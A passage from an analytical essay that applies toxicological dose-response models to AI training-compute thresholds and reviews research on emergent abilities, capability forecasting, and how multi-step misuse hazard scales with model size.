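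The Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The commission has been slower. In March its officials said they were on target to meet the order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In August more than 550 people joined a public meeting on the proposal, and officials refused requests for more time to comment because a delay would jeopardize the order's timetable, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). By September the date for the final rule had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

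## What would each dose-response model predict about AI models?

Compute thresholds suggest applying the toxicologists' dose-response curves to AI with training compute as the dose and hazard as the response. The chain of inference that Heim and Koessler describe gives a reason to expect some relation between the two, but it doesn't determine the shape of that relation. Using the LNT, threshold or hormesis model for the shape is an argument by analogy, and apparently no published study supports it, so the predictions below are hypotheses.

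The analogy also needs a baseline, like the cancer rate among people with no exposure. For AI, the baseline is the harm that people would do without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits across frontier companies, separates this baseline from the additional harm that AI makes possible in each misuse scenario. It estimates the additional harm using indicators such as benchmark scores. Nobody can measure hazard as directly as epidemiologists count deaths, but these estimates are a workable substitute.

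### Three predictions

Under LNT, every increase in compute adds hazard, even among small models. Strictly, the theory concerns only the very bottom of the curve. Rhomberg and colleagues explain in their 2011 reply, *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, that low-dose linearity means a positive slope at zero dose, and that the curve may bend higher up. The literal version matters little for AI, because a model trained with a million operations would be useless. The claim that matters for law is that more compute always adds hazard between about 10^21 (GPT-2) and 10^27 FLOP.

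A flat stretch would count against it, for example if a developer trained the same kind of model in several sizes and the larger ones were no better at dangerous tasks than the smaller ones. But, as with the 50 healthy rats, 50 failures in a row at a hacking task are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, and at that rate someone who ran the model thousands of times would often succeed. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

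The best physical argument for LNT also doesn't carry over to AI. It relies on each radiation track having its own small chance of starting a tumour, and individual training operations don't each have a chance of making a model dangerous. The argument from background cancers transfers better. Criminals already send fraudulent emails without AI, so a weak model that improves the emails slightly should lead to slightly more victims. But very few people are making biological weapons, and each of them has to get several difficult steps right, so slight help with one step may change nothing. If so, the curve for fraud could be roughly linear for weak models while the curve for biological weapons has something like a threshold, much as liver and bladder tumours followed different curves in the same strain of mouse.

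A threshold model predicts that AI models below some scale add no hazard. Difficult tasks might produce such a threshold, and so might society's defences. But the defences would have to stop all the harm from small models, just as DNA repair would have to fix all the damage from low doses, and spam filters, for example, always let some malicious messages through.

One clear case of a model below a threshold giving real extra help with serious harm would refute that threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns of such cases as algorithms improve. But a defender of the threshold model can answer each case by lowering the threshold or narrowing the class of models it covers. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool, counts against a threshold of 10^25 for all AI, but not against one for general-purpose language models. The prediction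 can fail only if its defenders name the threshold and the class of models beforehand.

For hormesis, the response has to be net harm (the harm that models cause minus the harm they prevent) rather than hazard, because hazard can't fall below zero. Hormesis then predicts that models up to some scale reduce the total harm to society and that larger models increase it.

According to Grinfeld's *An Enzymatic Hormesis Box* (2021), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette distinguishes three claims about hormesis. The first is that a noxious agent has a beneficial effect at low concentrations on some outcome in some setting, which she considers trivially true. The second is that this generalises across settings, outcomes and chemicals, which she considers demonstrably false. The third is that regulators should assume hormesis by default, which she considers ethically and scientifically questionable.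 The first claim is easy to grant for AI as well, since small models filter spam and flag fraudulent payments. It doesn't follow that small models reduce harm overall, or that regulators should presume they do.

Hormesis in AI would be less plausible if net harm rose from the smallest models upward, or if it were still falling at the largest. Any of these tests would have to hold users and safeguards constant, or a difference in exposure would look like a difference in hazard.

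### Smooth on which axis?

AI researchers usually plot training compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. This spreads out GPT-2 and the other early models, which would overlap at the left edge of an ordinary axis. But the choice of axis also changes which curves look smooth.

Take three invented curves for hazard H at training compute C, all of which pass through 1 at 10^26 FLOP:

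proportional: H = C / 10^26

linear in the logarithm: H = (log10 C − 22) / 4, and zero below 10^22

threshold: H = b × max(0, C − 10^25.5), with b chosen to give 1 at 10^26

| Training compute (FLOP) | Proportional | Linear in the logarithm | Threshold at 10^25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
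| 10^27 | 10 | 1.25 | about 14 |

The proportional curve is the plain form of LNT, but a reader who missed the label on the logarithmic axis would probably see a threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^25, three-fifths of the graph's width, the curve stays at or below 1% of its height at 10^27, then rises steeply.

The middle curve has a threshold, although it looks like LNT because it is a straight line on the logarithmic graph. It falls by the same amount with every tenfold reduction in compute, so it has to reach zero somewhere, in this case at 10^22 operations. Above that point, each extra operation adds the most hazard among the smallest models. Going from 10^22 to 10^23 adds as much hazard as going from 10^26 to 10^27, with a ten-thousandth of the extra operations.

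A linear dose-response can look like a threshold when dose is plotted on a logarithmic axis, because the plotted curve rises very slowly at first. *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response*, a toxicology article on inhaled nanoparticles, discusses a graph of this kind, where the data seem to show a threshold at a particle surface area of about 7 square centimetres. The article rejects that reading and recommends redrawing the data on linear axes and measuring accurately at low doses.

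The same question arises over emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller models' results. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes the typical graph, in which performance stays trivial over a range of compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale, and then rises sharply. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023), an opinion piece, objects that a linear relationship can produce such a graph, for example an accuracy of 25 + 0.3X, where X is the number of parameters.

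The objection is valid, but it doesn't explain the steepest jumps. If an ability is proportional to compute, ten times the compute gives ten times the ability. If a model does fifty times better than one a tenth of its size, the ability has grown more than proportionally, whichever axis the researchers used.

Which axis is better depends on the question. The ordinary axis suits the question of how much hazard another million dollars of computing would add, because computing costs are proportional to the number of operations. The logarithmic axis may be better for looking a year ahead, because training compute has tended to grow by a steady factor, which Heim and Koessler put at about four a year since 2010. One more year of that growth from 10^26 operations would take hazard from 1 to 4 on the proportional curve, but only to 1.15 on the logarithmic curve.

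### How much the small models matter

The three curves give the same hazard at 10^26 FLOP but very different hazards for smaller models, of which there are many more. Suppose there are 100 models of 10^24 FLOP for every model of 10^26, and for now that their hazards add up. On the proportional curve, the 100 small models have a combined hazard of 1, the same as the large model, so a law covering models above 10^25 FLOP would cover half the total hazard. On the logarithmic curve, the small models have a combined hazard of 50, and the law would cover about 2% of the total. On the threshold curve, with the threshold at 10^25.5 FLOP, the small models have no hazard, and the law would cover all of it.

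The choice between the EU's cutoff of 10^25 and the American states' 10^26 also depends on which curve is right. Models at the lower figure are three-quarters as hazardous as those at the higher one on the logarithmic curve, a tenth as hazardous on the proportional curve, and harmless on the threshold curve. Testing only the largest models can't settle which curve is right, for the same reason that data from atomic bomb survivors couldn't settle what 10 mSv does.

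### Where the comparison fails

The most serious problem is that training compute isn't really a dose. In toxicology, dose is how much of a substance someone receives, and potency is how much effect a given dose has. Training compute is a rough guide to potency, because it describes how a developer made a model and stays the same whether ten people use the model or a billion do. Dose corresponds to exposure, which is how *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. The paper proposes studying the health effects of AI as researchers study air pollution, with intensity and duration of use in place of concentration and duration.

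A less hazardous model can do more harm than a more hazardous one if more people use it. The simplest assumption is that harm equals hazard multiplied by use. A model with a hazard of 0.1 and a million users would then do 100 times as much harm as a model with a hazard of 1 and a thousand users, but a compute threshold might catch only the second.

A defender of compute thresholds can fairly reply that they are meant to track hazard and leave exposure to other rules. But the curves would then describe how hazard depends on training compute, which is like how a chemical's potency depends on its molecular structure. Toxicologists study that relationship and use it to decide which new chemicals to test first, but they don't expect it to follow LNT or any other dose-response curve. So toxicological evidence for one of the three shapes is not evidence that the curve for AI has the same shape.

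The data are also much worse. INWORKS compared more than 300,000 workers exposed to different doses of radiation. Developers have trained far fewer large models, and these differ in much more than compute, since the larger ones are mostly newer and have better data and methods. An analyst who plots hazard against compute across all models will therefore attribute to compute some of the effect of these other improvements. A single developer's models, trained the same way in several sizes, come closest to a controlled experiment.

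The agent also varies. Parikh and colleagues point out that developers update AI systems between measurements and that a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use it every day receive different exposures. An unexposed comparison group is hard to find too, because someone who has never used a chatbot may still have an AI system decide their insurance claim.

A radiation source has no aims, but someone planning an attack will look for the model that helps most, so the hazard that one model adds depends on which others the attacker can get. If a model with a hazard of 1 is freely available, a hundred models with a hazard of 0.5 each may add almost nothing, because the attacker will ignore them. The total hazard to society is then closer to the largest hazard than to the sum, and the figure of 50 above is far too high. If the best model is expensive or well guarded, the small models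 matter again.

Even without attackers, there is little reason to expect the effects to be additive. Radiation protection officers can add a worker's doses from different sources, but ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP aren't equivalent to one trained with 10^26. The effects on people also interact. Parikh and colleagues describe how one person's use of an AI system can change what appears in other people's feeds. They suspect that AI use is beneficial at moderate levels and harmful at extremes, which would be a kind of hormesis, but they say the shape of the response is unknown.

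### Earlier comparisons with chemicals and radiation

People have compared AI with toxic substances before, mostly to argue about how to regulate it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists dozens of metaphors, two of which involve pollution. One describes AI as polluting the environment through its supply chain and energy use, and the other describes it as a toxin that lowers the quality of online information. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compared AI to asbestos, arguing that AI ends up everywhere without anyone deciding to install it and may be hard to remove if it proves harmful.

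The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* comes closest to the present comparison, because it discusses LNT, thresholds and the American dispute over radiation. It again treats people's exposure to AI as the dose. One example is a system that consistently ranks certain job candidates a little lower, which does as much damage over time as an open rejection but is harder to see. The essay argues that regulators should take such cumulative harms seriously and keep the measurement of risk separate from decisions about how much risk to accept, since whoever chooses the default curve largely controls the conclusion. It also calls for more attention to narrow AI systems already in use, many of which no compute threshold would catch. It concedes that chemicals are easier to regulate in one respect, because there is a reasonably finite set of them, while AI models keep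 multiplying and a small change can alter how safe a model is.

The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020) borrows from REACH, the EU chemicals law that requires companies to register a substance and supply safety data before they can sell it. The author offers a thought experiment in which companies that deploy facial recognition or self-driving cars would have to do the same. REACH's numerical trigger is the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports, starting at one tonne a year. The nearest equivalent of that quantity for AI would be the number of users.

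Comparisons with nuclear bombs, treaties and power stations are far more common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. When these works discuss compute, they compare it to uranium, as a physical input that governments could control. Hatz notes that this comparison is limited because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and because anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy the model without the chips that trained it.

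LNT itself comes up in debates about the electricity supply for AI. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' claims about their urgent need for electricity have put pressure on nuclear regulators to reconsider LNT, so that power stations for data centres can be built faster.

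## Do capabilities rise smoothly with scale or appear suddenly?

If models below some scale can't do a task at all and slightly larger ones can, any harm that depends on the task will stay flat up to that threshold and then rise. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether abilities appear this way, mostly with evidence from harmless tests such as arithmetic, exam questions and unscrambling words.

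### Abilities that seemed to switch on

The debate's main term, *emergent abilities*, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It refers to abilities that larger models have, that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists the training compute at which each ability appeared, usually the point where scores had risen well above random guessing.

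Most of their examples use few-shot prompting, in which a tester shows the model a few solved problems and then a new one, without training it further. Wei's full list had 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The table gives a few of them. OpenAI developed GPT-3, and Google and DeepMind developed the other models.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
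|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

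All of these figures are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last row covers the word-meaning test, which GPT-3 failed at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suspected that the basic design was unsuitable, but PaLM kept that design, used about eight times as much compute, and passed. GPT-3's failure was therefore poor evidence that a larger model would fail too.

Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 2 × 10^22, and better training data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale. They also found that on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. This finding later became central to the dispute. The larger of these models gave the correct answer more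 probability, but not enough to raise their scores. Wei and colleagues could not explain why the scores started to rise when they did.

### How marking can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many emergent abilities come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

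probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

(Independence is a simplification, since one mistake often causes another.) For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy per token rises by 30 percentage points from the first row to the second, while whole-answer accuracy rises by only 11. From the third row to the fourth, a 9-point rise in accuracy per token raises whole-answer accuracy by 55 points. A small test exaggerates the contrast because the model in the first row, which gets about one answer in 1,000 right, would usually score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

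To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for perfect answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they marked the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer), the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under the all-or-nothing marking.

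Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other models in the debate, so they examined the published BIG-Bench results. The emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 main scoring methods, and two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no marks to full marks. When the researchers rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in its performance disappeared.

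They also created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. They trained networks of various sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly.

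The number of comparisons may also contribute to the apparent jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods per task and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper gives a million, apparently by mistake), and a few will show a jump by chance.

The rescoring is convincing for arithmetic, but it explains the flat stretch better than the steep rise. In the paper's model, whole-answer accuracy on an answer of L tokens equals e^(−L × loss per token). Raising it from 1% to 50% requires the loss per token to fall 6.6-fold, however long the answer is. If that loss halved with every tenfold increase in compute, the rise would take about 500 times more compute, so it would be gradual. When accuracy does go from 1% to 50% within one tenfold step, errors per token must therefore be falling fast too. Some published jumps may only reflect gaps in size between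 the models tested. The two largest GPT-3 models in the experiment differ 26-fold in parameters, so a gradual rise between them would look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that emergence is impossible.

### What rescoring leaves out

A partly correct answer is often of little use. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that for many practical and policy purposes, the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find a smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, and may not be able to predict the useful measure from the smooth one.

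How much this matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. A user who can check them easily and run the model thousands of times gains the ability gradually, as the number of attempts needed falls. One who has to rely on the first answer gets almost nothing until the model is much better.

On some tests, even the smooth measures change abruptly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of compute. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese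 exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also measured the probability that each model gave the correct option, and the turning point remained. It remained with the Brier score as well, although that had started to improve earlier. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of

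(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

where lower is better. Before the turning point the models did no better than this. They had learned to spread their bets evenly, but not which answers were right. Some of the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found could have the same cause.

What Du and colleagues found is a bend, not a jump. Snell and colleagues use a formula with the same shape:

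score = B + A × max(0, E − loss)

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how fast the score rises after that. This is the threshold model used in toxicology, with falling loss in place of rising dose.

Researchers disagree about why these tests have a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the questions are harder than the others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning to answer in multiple-choice form. If so, the jump reflects exam technique more than knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, was one of the eight sets on which scores improved from the start. The threshold of 2.2 isn't universal either, because, as Du and colleagues warn, losses from models trained on different text aren't directly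 comparable.

### The same model, trained many times

Most scaling graphs show one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from chance. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

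At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average over many runs rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes. Developers of the largest models are in that position because a single run can cost tens of millions of dollars.

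The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a smooth measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the scoring method didn't create the split. But the result also counts against the idea that an ability unlocks at the size where a graph jumps. Addition did require a minimum size of three layers, or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens). Successful models appeared abruptly at that minimum, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

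Repeating this with large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomised the final attention layer and the output layer. They then retrained each version from 80 starting points on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the right form, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. This is weaker evidence than the addition results, because the split mostly reflects whether runs answered in the right format.

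In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied at random between seeds. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller ones never did.

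The researchers traced the jump to a few attention heads. When they took the attention pattern from a copy of the model saved just after the jump and imposed it on a copy saved just before, most of the ability appeared. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the model, however its answers are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes, using continuous measurements of the models' internals.

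All these models are smaller than the full GPT-2, and the tasks are simple. A hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues, which Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, may reconcile these results with smooth scaling laws. In this hypothesis, language consists of a very large number of separate small skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If a model learns the skills at different times, thousands of small jumps add up to a smooth curve, but a task that needs several skills becomes possible only when the model learns the last of them.

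### Sudden and unpredictable are different

The word "emergent" is used for three different claims: that a change was abrupt, that nobody predicted it, and that no other measurement showed it coming. Water, for example, boils abruptly, but at a known temperature, and a thermometer shows it approaching that point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a philosophical paper, separates some of these claims. It reads Schaeffer and colleagues as arguing about predictability. On that reading, all-or-nothing marking is legitimate, but an ability isn't emergent if another measure makes it predictable.

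An AI capability that appears suddenly on one measure may improve steadily on another, and even a sudden change may be partly predictable. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped when answers were marked simply right or wrong, but the number of wrong digits had been falling steadily. In Du and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores began to rise abruptly, and a smoother measure on the same questions did not reveal the change in advance. Training loss could be used to predict it, but only by someone who already knew the loss at which other models' scores had begun to rise. In the addition experiments, nobody could have known whether a particular run would succeed, but anyone with enough earlier runs could have estimated the odds.

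For a developer or regulator deciding how to prepare for a larger model, the warning matters more than the shape of the curve.

### Forecasts and their errors

Forecasts work best for abilities that smaller models already show. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average pass rate on a set of coding problems by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. However, results on individual problems didn't always improve with scale.

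Averaging over many tasks also makes performance easier to predict, but it can hide how individual tasks behave. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the same study's 46 tasks individually and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

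Lourie and colleagues also found that modest changes in an experiment could alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean scaling law in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although both teams had trained models on some of the same text. Their set-ups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. An accurate forecast of a model's average score is therefore of little use for predicting any single ability.

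Predicting an ability that no existing model shows is much harder. Snell and colleagues found a partial solution. When they fine-tuned weak models on a task, the ability appeared at a higher loss, in models that would otherwise have scored no better than chance. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples and extrapolated back to almost none to predict the loss at which ordinary models would gain the ability. They made the predictions from versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

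| Task | How far ahead they could predict the turning point (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true turning point, measured in loss. This is a loose standard, because at around 10^22 FLOP a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a five- or sixfold difference in compute, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, which was fitted to other data. That is more than how far ahead they were predicting. When they used all their data, however, their errors were well within this limit. They also tried a harder case, a coding test on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters,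 with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

Compute is a weak basis for forecasts across different developers' models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gathered standard benchmark results for 77 public models from 21 families. A single measure of general ability, a weighted average of the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three measures captured about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same amount of compute.

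The researchers then used weaker models, mostly those trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, to predict how stronger models would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. With dozens of models on the graph instead of about five, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. Predictions based on the three ability measures were accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, while predictions from compute alone had much larger errors. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and by September the formulas had also proved accurate for newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

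Forecasting methods have improved since then, at least for familiar kinds of models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on other models' results, that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-shaped scaling laws.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate roughly the best score attainable with a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models also described newer ones, with the share of new models within the limit differing from the expected share by less than two percentage points. In mathematical reasoning, however, the limit kept rising, so developers got higher scores from the same pre-training compute.

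*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested several ways of predicting a new model's abilities from earlier models, and the size of the errors varied a lot from one period to another. Predictions based on comparing models in pairs underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had trained to work through many steps before answering. These models differed from the earlier ones that the method relied on, and their mathematical scores rose sharply. A forecast that extends an old trend is likely to fail when developers change how they train models.

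Measurements inside a model might give warning without relying on such trends. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports on 30 small language models with the same design but different random seeds. Each eventually learned induction, the ability to recognise a sequence it has seen before and continue it. An attention head that looks at the previous token has to form first. The timing of this head's formation almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models would learn induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 15% of training in advance.

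The head alone was sometimes an unreliable sign. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the head gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the models couldn't learn induction. A rule that combined the head with other parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method requires researchers to know an ability's mechanism in advance, which they do for induction but not for something as complicated as debugging a large program.

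### General ability

DeepMind assumes in its safety plan that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. If capabilities jumped suddenly, testers might have no time to prepare between a model that lacks a capability and one that has it. DeepMind therefore has an interest in this assumption being true, but it also presents the evidence against it in its 2025 review.

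The review found that most reported cases of emergence involve jumps of no more than 50 percentage points, and that only a few involve a model going from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a test its designers chose because language models did badly on it. Both cases involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in compute, and developers rarely take steps that large between models. Broad benchmarks, which average over many subjects, showed no large jumps, though scores on them weren't always easy to predict. In one study, extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute gave errors of up to 20 points.

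The review concludes that large, sudden jumps in general capability are rare relative to the inputs to AI development. Progress could still be sudden in time if AI systems begin to do much of the research themselves, because those inputs could then grow very fast. The review's evidence also runs only to early 2025, and many of the studies it cites varied the scale of the models but not the methods for getting the best performance out of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that a new method could abruptly make models already in use more capable.

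Overall, the evidence suggests that general ability grows smoothly with scale, while individual abilities follow a mixture of patterns. Within a model family, Ruan and colleagues' measure of general ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. This depends partly on the units, because ten extra points on a benchmark may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. The curve has no threshold at which models in general become capable. Some individual abilities do have real turning points, but at widely different amounts of compute. The turning points in the table of emergent abilities span a 28,000-fold range, and the turning point for the same arithmetic differed about fivefold between GPT-3 and LaMDA.

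## When does growing capability turn into serious hazard?

Most of the tests in the last section score one skill at a time. Breaking into a company or making a weapon takes several skills in sequence, and lacking one of them usually makes the project fail. Hazard can therefore rise abruptly even when a model's individual skills improve smoothly. But attackers differ in which skills they already have, so an improving model becomes useful to some long before others, which makes total hazard rise more gradually.

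### One missing step

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If p1 is the probability of completing the first step, p2 the probability of completing the second once the first has worked, and so on, then

probability of success = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

A similar multiplication made GPT-3's arithmetic scores jump, but researchers could choose to give partial credit for sums, and attackers usually get none.

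The invented numbers below follow four models, each more capable than the last, through a five-step project whose last step is the hardest.

| Model | Success on each of steps 1–4 | Success on step 5 | Average over the steps | Whole project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.006% |
| B | 80% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.04% |
| C | 95% | 1% | 76% | 0.8% |
| D | 99% | 50% | 89% | 48% |

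The average rises by 12 to 24 points from each model to the next, but the chance of finishing stays below 1% for the first three models and then reaches 48% for model D. Someone who tracked only the average would see nothing unusual about model D, and someone who tracked only finished projects would have had almost no warning of it.

The rise is less sudden if the attacker can retry. A person who can freely repeat the fifth step 1,000 times will complete it 63% of the time with model B, and the whole project 26% of the time. Software often allows this, while a failed laboratory experiment uses up weeks and materials. Alternative routes also help the attacker. If two independent ways of doing a step each work 30% of the time, at least one works 51% of the time. According to the paper, simply multiplying the steps' success rates understates the danger wherever attackers have such a choice.

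### Attackers who lack different things

A beginner may need help with all five steps, an experienced criminal only with the fifth, and a government's hackers with none. Each has a threshold, the scale at which a model first makes a real difference to what they can do. Because these thresholds differ, as people's tolerance of a poison does, the total hazard can rise smoothly with scale even if each threshold is sharp.

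The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from data. Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^26.5 FLOP, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2). The middle column of the table gives the share of actors whom a model of each scale would help. The other columns give that share if the actors are more alike or more varied.

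| Training compute (FLOP) | Actors much alike (SD 0.1) | Moderately varied (SD 0.5) | Very varied (SD 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25.5 | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 10^26 | 0% | 16% | 31% |
| 10^26.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
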